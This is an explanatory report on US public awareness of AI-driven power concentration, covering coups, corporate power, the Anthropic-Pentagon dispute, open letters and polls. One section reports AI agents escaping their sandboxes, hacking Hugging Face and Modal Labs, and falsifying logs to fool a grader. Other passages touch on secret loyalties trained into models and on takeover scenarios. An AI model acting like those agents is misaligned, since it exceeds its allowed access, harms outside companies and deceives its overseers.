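# Public awareness of AI-driven power risks in the United States and the case for political mobilisation

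## What the warnings about AI and power say

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which used to need human judgement, such as writing, programming, recognising faces or deciding who gets a loan. Most recent progress has come from large general-purpose models. The companies that build them now also sell agents, programs that act for a user by, for example, sending emails or buying things. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models. Those that train them are usually called frontier developers, and the American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

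Researchers, campaigners and some people inside the industry warn that AI could cause power concentration, meaning a shift of economic, political or military power to a small group. They disagree about how it would happen. Some focus on the market power of technology companies. Others ask what would happen to politics if machines replaced the people whose cooperation every ruler needs. Still others worry about misuse by the powerful, where a government or company uses AI against the people it should answer to, for example through mass surveillance. The accounts overlap, but they rest on different evidence, so one could be right and another badly wrong.

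### Corporate power

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, set out the market version of the warning in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. According to the report, engineers learned around 2012 that they could make models much better simply by giving existing methods more data and more computing power, which in practice means specialised chips in large data centres. Google, Microsoft and Meta already had the data, infrastructure and cash to do this, and they hired much of the talent. Challengers arrived with the boom of 2023, but the best known took money from incumbents, with Microsoft funding OpenAI, and Amazon and Google funding Anthropic. In 2025, AI Now found much the same firms leading the market.

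*AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* (2026) warns that agents could make it harder to switch between AI companies and so weaken competition. Its author, von Thun, runs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group. He concedes that models are fairly easy to swap and that their makers compete fiercely, but he expects an agent that has learned a person's preferences and can get into their bank account, calendar and email to be much harder to leave than a chatbot. The largest firms also have an advantage in distribution, because they can put their agents where people already are. Google's search engine and Android phones come with its Gemini model, for example, while people who use WhatsApp or Instagram get Meta's Muse and those who use Office get Microsoft's Copilot. A company that controlled such a gateway could charge sellers high commissions, watch its users closely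 or steer what they buy. The institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026) extends this concern from markets to political power.

Companies turn a strong market position into political influence partly by ordinary means. In Exame's *Monopólio das big techs coloca democracia em risco, alerta pesquisador* (2026), the Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz describes companies that lobby on a huge scale and finance campaigns to elect friendly politicians and defeat unfriendly ones. AI Now adds some routes particular to AI. Companies argue that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China, seek subsidies and public contracts, and press for electricity to run their data centres. They also sell systems to employers and government agencies, which use them on workers, applicants and migrants who often cannot see how decisions are made or contest them.

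Market power is better documented than political power. US courts have found that Google illegally maintained monopolies in search and advertising, which casts doubt on Kurz's view that today's technology giants, unlike the trusts of the Gilded Age, built their power entirely within the law. Political power is harder to measure because records of lobbying and campaign spending do not show which votes the money changed.

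Unusually, AI Now's account does not depend on AI working very well, because the cloud companies gain from the data centre boom even if AI disappoints. The institute thinks the industry oversells its products, and it called the market a bubble in 2025, when it could find no profitable use for them. That judgement is now dated, though von Thun, writing in late November 2026, still saw legitimate doubts about productivity and profits.

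### Extreme power concentration

The second account depends on AI working extremely well. Its standard introduction is *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by Rose Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice. She describes an outcome far more extreme than a few companies being very rich, in which a small number of people would make all the important decisions about the future and nearly everybody else would have no meaningful say.

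The argument begins with labour. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Whoever runs an undertaking of that size has to pay its workers and persuade them that it is worth doing, or at least tolerable. If AI systems did the work, there would be no workers to persuade. Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that AI would make it easier to turn money into labour. A billionaire who wants to hire today may find that people lack the skills, don't want the job, or can't coordinate in large numbers. With AI, he would need only more computing power to run more copies.

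AI research is a kind of labour, so a developer whose systems could do it might use them to build better systems, which would do the research faster still. Writers on the subject call a runaway version of this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. A rival that started a few months behind could end up too far behind to catch up.

80,000 Hours describes several ways AI capabilities could lead to political control, and these could reinforce one another. The most dramatic is a power grab, in which a person or small group deliberately tries to take power illegitimately with the help of AI. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought paper (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), covers this case at length. Officials might build military AI systems to obey a head of state rather than the law. A developer might train a secret loyalty into a system, so that it appears to behave as intended while serving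 someone else. (Researchers have already trained hidden objectives into models, but so far only basic ones that are easy to detect.) An attacker with a large lead in hacking might disable or take over many military systems at once.

AI could also concentrate power more slowly, through wealth. Roughly half of world output, about $50 trillion a year, goes to paying people for their work. If a similar share one day paid for AI, and AI companies supplied most of the tax revenue, a government would have much less reason to care whether its citizens were healthy, educated or content. Finally, AI could concentrate power through information. People who cannot keep up with events may rely on AI advisers built by these companies, and may not notice the shift in power or agree on what to do about it.

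In the scenario Hadshar described to Qureshi, the United States still holds elections, but party insiders pick the candidates with the help of biased AI systems, and the candidates compete over who will give the best benefits to a population without jobs. Elections do not settle foreign policy or investment. Strikes lose their force because nobody has labour to withhold. Courts and legislatures keep their formal powers, but she doubts that they would still work, because they developed around human speeds and abilities. The argument that citizens should act while they still have leverage also comes from this scenario. Political scientists and media scholars who write about AI and elections have a milder version of the same worry. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, predict that AI may add to the concentration of wealth and power and leave only a façade of democracy.

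Nearly all of these warnings are forecasts. Hadshar says she is predicting something far more extreme than anything in the past, and that if AI stopped improving tomorrow she would worry only about moderate concentration of power, of a kind history has seen before. The timing is also very uncertain. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the same researchers put the full automation of all occupations at 2116. It is unclear how to interpret a 69-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions. The field is tiny, a few dozen people by the profile's estimate, and Hadshar contributed to all three of the texts above, so they amount to one developed argument rather than three independent findings.

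### Misuse by governments

Governments can misuse today's AI without any further breakthrough. Agencies can already collect far more records than their staff could read, and software can read them. AI systems can also flag people for deportation or cut off their benefits faster than an official could review their files. AI Now points to immigration enforcement as the clearest current case, with frequent rights violations that began before AI was used there. The warnings also cover weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision.

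The most public American dispute about such uses broke out in February 2026. Anthropic had supplied its model, Claude, to the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), stressed that he wanted the military to use AI and that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks. But he refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the model for "all lawful purposes". Common Dreams reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, dismissed the worry as a fake narrative and said that no company would dictate how the department makes operational decisions.

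The department then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to keep the company's products out of defence contracts. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. But in September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other by two votes to one, and Anthropic has challenged that ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products altogether, a spokesperson told MeriTalk.

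Several writers on power concentration have cited the episode, and *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* calls it a warning shot. The episode shows that a government will press a supplier to drop its limits and punish it for refusing, but not that the government used Claude to spy on Americans or meant to.

### One unlawful order, with and without AI

An example makes it easier to judge the idea that cooperation is a check on power. Suppose a president gives a federal agency a plainly unlawful order to find the organisers of a protest movement and hold them until an election is over. Somebody has to write the instructions, and lawyers have to approve them or choose not to object. Analysts match phone and travel records to names, supervisors approve the list, officers make the arrests and guards hold the prisoners. Suppose this takes 300 people, 200 at desks and 100 in the field.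 These numbers are invented for illustration.

If each person had a 1 per cent chance of refusing or of calling a journalist, independently of the others, the chance that all 300 would go along would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. If AI systems did the desk work and only the 100 officers and guards were left, the chance that everyone would go along would rise to about 37 per cent. If machines could also do the arresting and guarding, and only ten people were left, it would be about 90 per cent.

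Real officials influence one another's decisions. *The Law of Constitutional Capture* argues that officials follow a rule because they expect other officials to follow it, so a visible refusal can spread, and so can obedience. Coups work in much the same way. The notes to the 80,000 Hours profile list several that succeeded with very small forces: 150 soldiers in Gabon in the 1960s, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten in Ghana in 1981. The plotters needed few helpers because the rest of the army stood aside. Governments rely on the large number of people who could step in to protect them, and automation would shrink that number too.

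The percentages also don't show that replacing people with AI reduces the number of independent decisions. Two hundred analysts each make their own decision, while two hundred copies of one model are closer to a single decision, made by whoever trained it. If the model was trained to refuse such orders, it might be a firmer check than the analysts, but otherwise the check is gone.

Anthropic has tried to build this kind of refusal into its model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values the company wants Claude to have. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, quotes a passage that compares Claude with a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters and directs it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. In the supply chain case before the D.C. Circuit, the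 government showed that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and it feared deaths if the model refused during an operation. The majority found that fear reasonable and held that a risk could justify exclusion without any hostile intent by the developer, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Under current law, then, the same capacity to refuse that could make a model a check on unlawful orders can also lead the Pentagon to exclude it.

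The government's position has some merit, since a refusal that a private company writes into software gives a veto to people nobody elected. An article in Lawfare objects to the word "constitution" on related grounds, since a constitution limits a ruler to protect the ruled, and Anthropic wrote its document mainly for Claude to read. 80,000 Hours favours research on training AI systems to follow the law instead of their maker's values. That would help against plainly unlawful orders, but less where the law is unclear and the person giving the order is also the one who claims it is legal.

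### What the sceptics dispute

The most sweeping objection is that the technology behind the extreme scenarios does not exist. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) reviewed the record from 2023 to 2025 and found no sustained self-improvement or strategic awareness, only narrow and imperfect statistical tools. On this view, talk of existential risk mostly distracts from the concentration of computing power and surveillance in a few companies. The article therefore accepts most of the first account but rejects a premise of the second. The word "narrow" looks less accurate now than when the article came out in December 2025. Von Thun notes that agents progressed very quickly from struggling to open browser links to making purchases and reservations, and that agents carried out several hacks against businesses and governments in 2026. None of this is an intelligence explosion, and the sceptics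 could still be right about that.

Hadshar thinks the strongest objection is that almost everyone, including most of today's powerful people, stands to lose from extreme concentration of power and so has reason to stop it. Competition might keep several developers level, and voters, courts and the press might redistribute the gains as they have done before. She replies that people can only coordinate against something they can see. Progress may be too fast for them to follow, companies and officials have reasons to hide what they are doing, and AI advice may be subtly skewed. Qureshi asked why anyone would trust an AI system's account of the people who own it. Hadshar answered that people learned to believe much of what they read on the internet, and that the volume of information may leave them little choice. She granted that people might stop using AI advice if it became bad enough, which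 would offer some protection.

This exchange does not settle much. Whether institutions would adapt in time depends on how fast the change comes, and nobody knows that.

A more practical difficulty is that a measure against one would-be ruler can help another. Government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Audits for secret loyalties could also remove a safeguard if a well-meaning company had planned to switch off systems that a government was abusing. 80,000 Hours adds that loud warnings may give ambitious people ideas or set off a scramble for power. For now it advises most people to keep the risk in mind without working on it directly, which is hard to reconcile with a mass campaign.

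### Why this is not the same as losing control of AI

The best-known warning about AI is that systems could escape human control and pursue goals nobody gave them. Alignment, the effort to prevent this, means making AI do what its developers or users intend. Another warning is that AI could concentrate power even if it obeys. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* makes the strongest version of this argument. It claims that sensible business decisions can compound to concentrate power without misaligned AI or bad people, and that success in alignment may make the problem worse, since a dictator would want a perfectly obedient army.

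The two dangers overlap in practice. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that someone who seized power with AI would have to trust it and would have few people left to monitor it, so a human coup might make an AI coup easier. Some remedies, such as audits for hidden objectives, address both dangers, but others reduce one while increasing the other. Having a single developer appeals to people who fear engineered diseases or losing control of AI, because that developer would have no rival to race against and fewer people would have access to dangerous tools. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2026) takes those dangers seriously but objects that a handful of private companies would then decide who may work at the frontier. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is dangerous may not be thinking of a human coup or an AI one,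 and the answer doesn't show which they fear if they are.

### From a warning to a law

A warning has to pass through several steps before it changes American policy, and it can fail at any of them. The first is awareness, the share of people who have heard of the risk. Concern is the share who say, when asked, that it worries them. Salience is how high the issue ranks against others when people judge what matters or decide how to vote. A voter may know about the Anthropic dispute and dislike what the Pentagon did, but still choose a candidate based on grocery prices because the dispute is less salient to her.

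Action means what people do politically about an issue, such as signing petitions, calling officials, protesting, donating or voting. Mobilisation means moving people from opinion to action. Policy is what the government then does, through a statute, a regulation or a decision not to act. Some warnings are aimed at officials instead of the public. Persuading officials directly is called an inside strategy, and putting pressure on them through the public is called an outside strategy.

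Much depends on a message's frame, the aspect of the issue it puts first, such as jobs, children, power or extinction. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026) tries to move readers from one frame to another. The essay calls the concentrated wealth and power of technology companies the greatest existential risk facing society today, and treats opposition to data centres as just a starting point for limiting that power. Neighbours who fight a data centre over their electricity bills may go on to challenge the companies' power, or they may stop once they win cheaper electricity, leaving control of AI unchanged.

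## How the warnings reached the American public

Most warnings about AI and power came from specialists writing for other specialists. Americans have heard about AI's dangers mainly through open letters, essays and resignations by company insiders, popular books and films, and news events. Many of the best-known warnings since 2023 have concerned extinction or loss of control. Power came up most directly in two essays by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and in his company's dispute with the Pentagon.

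### Open letters from 2023 to 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the first widely noticed letter in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The signatories asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wrote that unelected technology leaders should not decide whether to risk losing control of civilisation, and they expected AI to disrupt democracy, but they did not describe a small group using AI to take power. Tran (2025) recounts in *The Age of AI Anxiety* that governments responded with summits, statements and frameworks but little that anyone could enforce, and that the companies kept releasing larger models.

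In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked for no particular policy and did not mention power. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) says the statement did more than any similar effort to win public and media attention, but finds little strong evidence that such warnings made people more interested in regulating AI. Its authors have a stake in that finding, since they argue for a different kind of message and two of the four work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risks.

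In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published another statement, whose signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The signatories' concerns included disempowerment and the loss of freedom and civil liberties. This was closer to a warning about power than the earlier texts were, although it left open whether machines or their owners would disempower people. The statement also went further than those texts by requiring public support, which would give ordinary people something like a veto.

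### Amodei on seizing power

A much fuller warning about power came from inside the industry in January 2026, in Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. A whole section covers the use of AI to seize or wield power, which he thought was probably substantially more worrying than its use by individuals and small groups to cause mass destruction.

Like Hadshar, he started from the premise that AI would free rulers from needing people to carry out their orders. He feared four uses: swarms of autonomous armed drones, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person, and strategic advice to rulers. As an example of surveillance, he wrote that the US government could probably record every conversation people hold in public places without violating the Constitution. Until now nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of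 many or most citizens.

Amodei ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres and, last, AI companies. He admitted it was awkward to include his own industry, but he thought AI companies could use their products to brainwash the tens or hundreds of millions of people they reach. He proposed that companies publicly promise not to brainwash people, stockpile military hardware or let any one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

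The ranking suits an American company that sells to the American military, though it could still be right. Amodei wants democracies to arm themselves with AI against autocracies, but he concedes that they could use these weapons on their own people. He was especially afraid that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He proposed ruling out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether, but treating autonomous weapons with great caution rather than banning them, because democracies may need them for defence.

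The essay was 20,000 words long, and most people who knew of it had probably heard about it second-hand. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, called it a must-read, but more for its remedies than its warnings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) listed job loss first among Amodei's specific warnings and AI with the power of a nation state second. In his review, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Amodei was writing for people who knew the basics but had not thought much about the subject, and who would listen because of who he was.

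In June Amodei followed it with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which warned of a "surprise seizure of power" and proposed laws to address the concerns he had raised in January. Courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, would oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps through an off switch held by judges or a legal review panel. The government could not use such weapons against Americans. It also could not buy personal data from private companies and analyse it in bulk, which current law allows. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have a right to AI advice at least as capable as the government's own.

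He also applied the warning to companies, citing the East India Company and the American Gilded Age as cases where businesses captured a state or began to act like one. These proposals on AI and power are among the most specific that anyone has put before a general audience. The essay also covered job losses, drug approval, safety testing and foreign policy.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

A month after the January essay, Amodei and the government publicly clashed over some of his limits. He refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. People with no interest in forecasts about superintelligence could now read about a current dispute over what a government may do with AI.

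By 26 February, more than 200 employees of Anthropic's rivals Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits, according to *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), a news report reposted on a blog. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to get their employers to agree to what Anthropic had refused. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, they said that officials wanted to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this could work only while none of the companies knew the others' positions.

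The signatories wanted to remove that uncertainty. Their reasoning resembles the argument that officials find it easier to refuse an unlawful order when they can see colleagues refusing. That reasoning also makes this the open letter that dealt most directly with misuse by the powerful. The signatories had some leverage because their employers needed their skills, but they could not bind the companies. A letter from a few hundred engineers also does not show that the wider public cared.

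Anthropic saw the dispute as being about surveillance and weapons, while the Pentagon saw it as being about whether a supplier could tell the military what to do. The later court rulings did not settle this disagreement, because they concerned the government's right to exclude Anthropic as a supplier. Someone who followed the news could reasonably have worried that either the government or Anthropic wanted too much power.

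### The break-ins of summer 2026

In the year's next big AI story, AI agents broke into a company's systems with no malicious human involved. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well AI can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them away from outside systems, but the sandboxes shared a software repository and the agents began to communicate through it. They worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, in search of answers to the tasks. Then they altered their own activity records to fool the automated grader.

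OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July and said its agents had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and usually an advocate of rapid progress, said it was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". OpenAI paused training of its models, and Altman said the industry might have to slow down so that society could adapt.

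Nobody ordered the attack, so it was neither a power grab nor misuse by the powerful. It is indirectly relevant to power risks, because a group that could reliably direct such a swarm would need few human accomplices. But the obvious lesson for newspaper readers was that a leading company had lost control of its software. That lesson suggests remedies such as better containment and more testing, which would not stop someone from using an obedient AI to seize or abuse power.

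### The employees' letter

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, 28 July. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

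Mowshowitz reprinted the employees' open letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing that process, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also wanted stronger oversight and complained that competition made it hard for any company or country to hold back alone. They did not mention that AI might concentrate power.

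Mowshowitz also quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's, 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's and almost nobody from Musk's xAI. These shares are small, but senior people signed at a higher rate, and it is unusual for so many employees to ask the government to prepare ways of restraining their own industry.

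The wording was deliberately loose. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, complained that a phrase like "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but defended it because it let people with different fears sign the same text. Anyone worried about a company or president seizing power could sign too, but lawmakers reading the text could tell only that the signatories were alarmed, not how many of them feared a seizure of power.

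Some news coverage changed the employees' request slightly. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported accurately that they wanted tools to slow AI development if it became necessary, and MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quoted the request. But 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story on a Philadelphia television station's website, reported that they had urged the government to slow development so that safety measures could catch up. People who saw only that version would have thought the employees wanted a slowdown now.

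Another July statement, "We Must Act Now", focused mainly on the economy. In it, more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates urged governments and businesses to prepare at once for a change that could be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *'We Must Act Now'* (2026).

### A call to slow down, and who would be in charge

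In September, Amodei went further than the employees' letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the improvement of their models now. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

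He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law was an obstacle. Third, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. At the start of the essay, he listed the main risks as loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. He did not list the seizure of power, which had filled a section in January and much of another in June, although he did warn against leaving AI to authoritarian governments and wrote that society must have a say in how people use it.

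In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto Romero, who writes about AI, reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the plan, while President Trump rejected a slowdown. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

American critics then made it an argument about power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's fears are sincere but objects to letting the industry supervise itself. Amodei compared his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government forces them to. He also argues that evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the engineers beside them would eventually apply for the engineers' jobs, and that evaluators paid well by Anthropic's funders would not be independent. He thinks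 the arrangement would resemble the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the company's fraud.

The American Conservative reaches a similar conclusion from the right. It argues that only rich, established companies could afford to meet the new rules, so the plan would create a cartel. It also points to personal ties between Anthropic and METR, the evaluator Amodei gave as an example. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister.

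Karpf overstates one part of his case, because Amodei had proposed a good deal more than self-regulation. In June he called for compulsory testing by outsiders and a government power to block dangerous models, and in September he asked governments to make other companies match Anthropic's commitment. Karpf's objection still holds until a law exists, since Anthropic can withdraw what it has promised. Readers who came to the essay through these critics saw concentration of power presented mainly as a reason to distrust Amodei.

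NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit earlier in September and warned that AI could kill all humans. Romero says that concern about AI safety went mainstream after Coxon's announcement. That may be so, but the announcement came within weeks of METR's report on the break-ins and days before Amodei's essay, and the timing doesn't show which of them changed people's minds.

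### Books, films and online scenarios

Campaigners often hope for a work like *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that around 100 million Americans watched in 1983. Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the films that made an issue more prominent in people's minds. They think it worked because nuclear war already felt real to viewers. Millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, and schools taught children about Hiroshima. A takeover by AI has no such precedent. Most people know the idea from *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* instead, and Trippenbach and colleagues worry that these films make the danger look like something for superheroes to deal with. Audiences also learn from them to expect the machines themselves to be the enemy, which prepares them poorly for the idea that the threat could be a president or chief executive whose machines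 are obedient.

The most prominent recent book has the same emphasis. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, became a New York Times bestseller in 2025, and its title states its thesis. *AI 2027*, an online scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, is more relevant to power. AI destroys humanity in one of its two endings, while in the other people stay in control but a small committee of officials and executives decides what the most capable systems will do. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario briefly drew media attention but doubt that it moved the public to act. They suspect that people find its runaway growth unrealistic because most of us are bad at imagining exponential change. They infer this from psychological research on other topics and have not tested it on readers of the scenario.

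### What people searched for

Trippenbach and colleagues looked at Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025 to see whether the warnings had made people curious. Interest in "AI extinction" grew over the period but stayed very low. It peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. The British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect.

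Searches for "AI suicide", by contrast, jumped three times, each time after news coverage of a suicide that followed conversations with a chatbot. The coverage was about a Belgian man in April 2023, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, in October 2024, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, in August 2025. The last jump was the most important for policy because searches for "AI regulation", until then close to zero, rose with it. Searches for "AI extinction" rose too, but Trippenbach and colleagues regard that as a side effect of the same story.

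The pattern fits their argument that people respond to harms they can imagine in their own families, but it is weak evidence of what Americans knew because the data cover the whole world. The European Union began to apply rules for general-purpose AI models in early August 2025, so some people looking up regulation may have been Europeans checking what the law required of them.

Google Trends, the tool they used, also doesn't publish the number of searches. It takes a term's share of all searches and scales the results so that the highest point on the chart is 100. In a hypothetical week when 5 million people searched for one term and 50,000 for another, if the first term stood at 100, the second would stand at 1 and be barely visible. "AI regulation" shared a chart with a subject that had just caused a worldwide surge, so its line could look flat even if many people were searching for it.

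People can also know about a danger without searching for it. Someone who has watched a long television report may feel no need to look it up, and someone frightened may prefer not to. Others use different search terms. A person worried about extinction might type "will AI kill us", and one worried about surveillance might type the name of a company. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that searches are volatile, react to sudden news and do not necessarily predict lasting mobilisation.

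The larger problem is that Trippenbach and colleagues did not chart a search term for AI and power, so their figures can't show whether people were curious about AI and dictatorship, corporate control or government surveillance. The figures also stop in September 2025, before the Pentagon dispute, the break-ins and all of Amodei's 2026 essays. To track salience over time, Trippenbach and colleagues recommend repeating the same kind of survey and recording what people do, such as donating to campaign groups or joining them.

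## What Americans think about AI and power, and how much it weighs with them

Opinion polls are a better guide than search data to whether Americans worry about AI and power, though few pollsters ask about the two together. In 2026, pollsters asked about the power of technology companies, the motives of AI companies and the effects of AI on the country, and the answers were mostly negative. It is harder to tell whether these views affect how people vote.

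### Polls about the power of companies

In June 2026, 52 per cent of registered voters thought Big Tech was a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47 per cent thought the opposite, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026). In 2019, 35 per cent were more worried about technology companies and 58 per cent about the government. From 12 to 15 June 2026, a Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly surveyed 1,002 voters picked at random from a national voter file.

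The five-point lead for Big Tech could really be a tie. With about 1,000 interviews, each share could be off by 3 points either way, and because a voter who leaves one side usually joins the other, the gap between the two shares could be off by about 6 points. Big Tech was 23 points behind in 2019, and a swing of 28 points is far too big to be an accident of sampling.

Chris Anderson, the Democratic pollster, thinks AI has made voters reconsider where power lies. That may be right, but the question was about Big Tech in general, and some voters may have been thinking of social media or Elon Musk's role in politics. A change of president can't explain the swing, since Donald Trump was in office both times. The question also made people choose between big government and Big Tech, although warnings about AI often involve both. Someone afraid that a president would use a company's software against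 protesters had to pick one. Republicans and independents split about evenly, while very conservative voters chose big government by 11 points.

From 13 to 15 May, CBS News and YouGov gave 2,064 adults a list of possible reasons why AI companies encourage people to use AI. *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that big majorities thought the companies wanted to give themselves more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine or make everyday tasks easier. This question links AI to power more plainly than most, but people might say the same about the motives of oil companies or banks, and the answers don't show that people expect the AI companies to succeed.

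A third poll came from an interested party, the Little Tech Association, which represents about 200 smaller technology companies and exists to limit the power of their giant competitors. Its largest funders include the start-up investor Y Combinator and the review site Yelp. YouGov interviewed 1,275 adults for the association between 6 and 13 July, and 71 per cent said that large technology companies have too much power, while 2 per cent said too little, according to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power*. 68 per cent favoured using existing antitrust laws against technology companies and only 3 per cent were against. More than a quarter took neither side, so many people may not have thought much about it.

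The sponsor chose the questions and would have welcomed a result like this. Still, the 71 per cent figure is consistent with the other two polls, which news organisations paid for.

Many Americans distrust both the companies and the government on AI. Two-thirds of the people in the CBS poll thought government policy would certainly or probably fail to make sure that AI is used appropriately. In the Little Tech poll, fewer than one in five trusted Big Tech to manage the development of AI, and nearly half trusted none of the institutions listed, which included small businesses, Congress and the Trump administration. Many Americans therefore want someone to restrain the companies but don't trust anyone who could, a difficulty they share with the specialists who write about power concentration.

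### Concern about AI in general

Most polls on AI ask about its overall effects. For *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March. It repeated some of the questions between 16 June and 19 July with 1,320 adults, nearly all of them the same people, and published both sets of results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February, which asked about a longer period than Annenberg did. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers a yearly survey with Bentley University, which asks about present harm and good.

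| Poll | Subject of the question | Negative or more harm | Positive or more good | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February to March | Impact on the US over 10 years | 42% | 17% | 32% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June to July | Impact on the US over 10 years | 39% | 18% | 35% |
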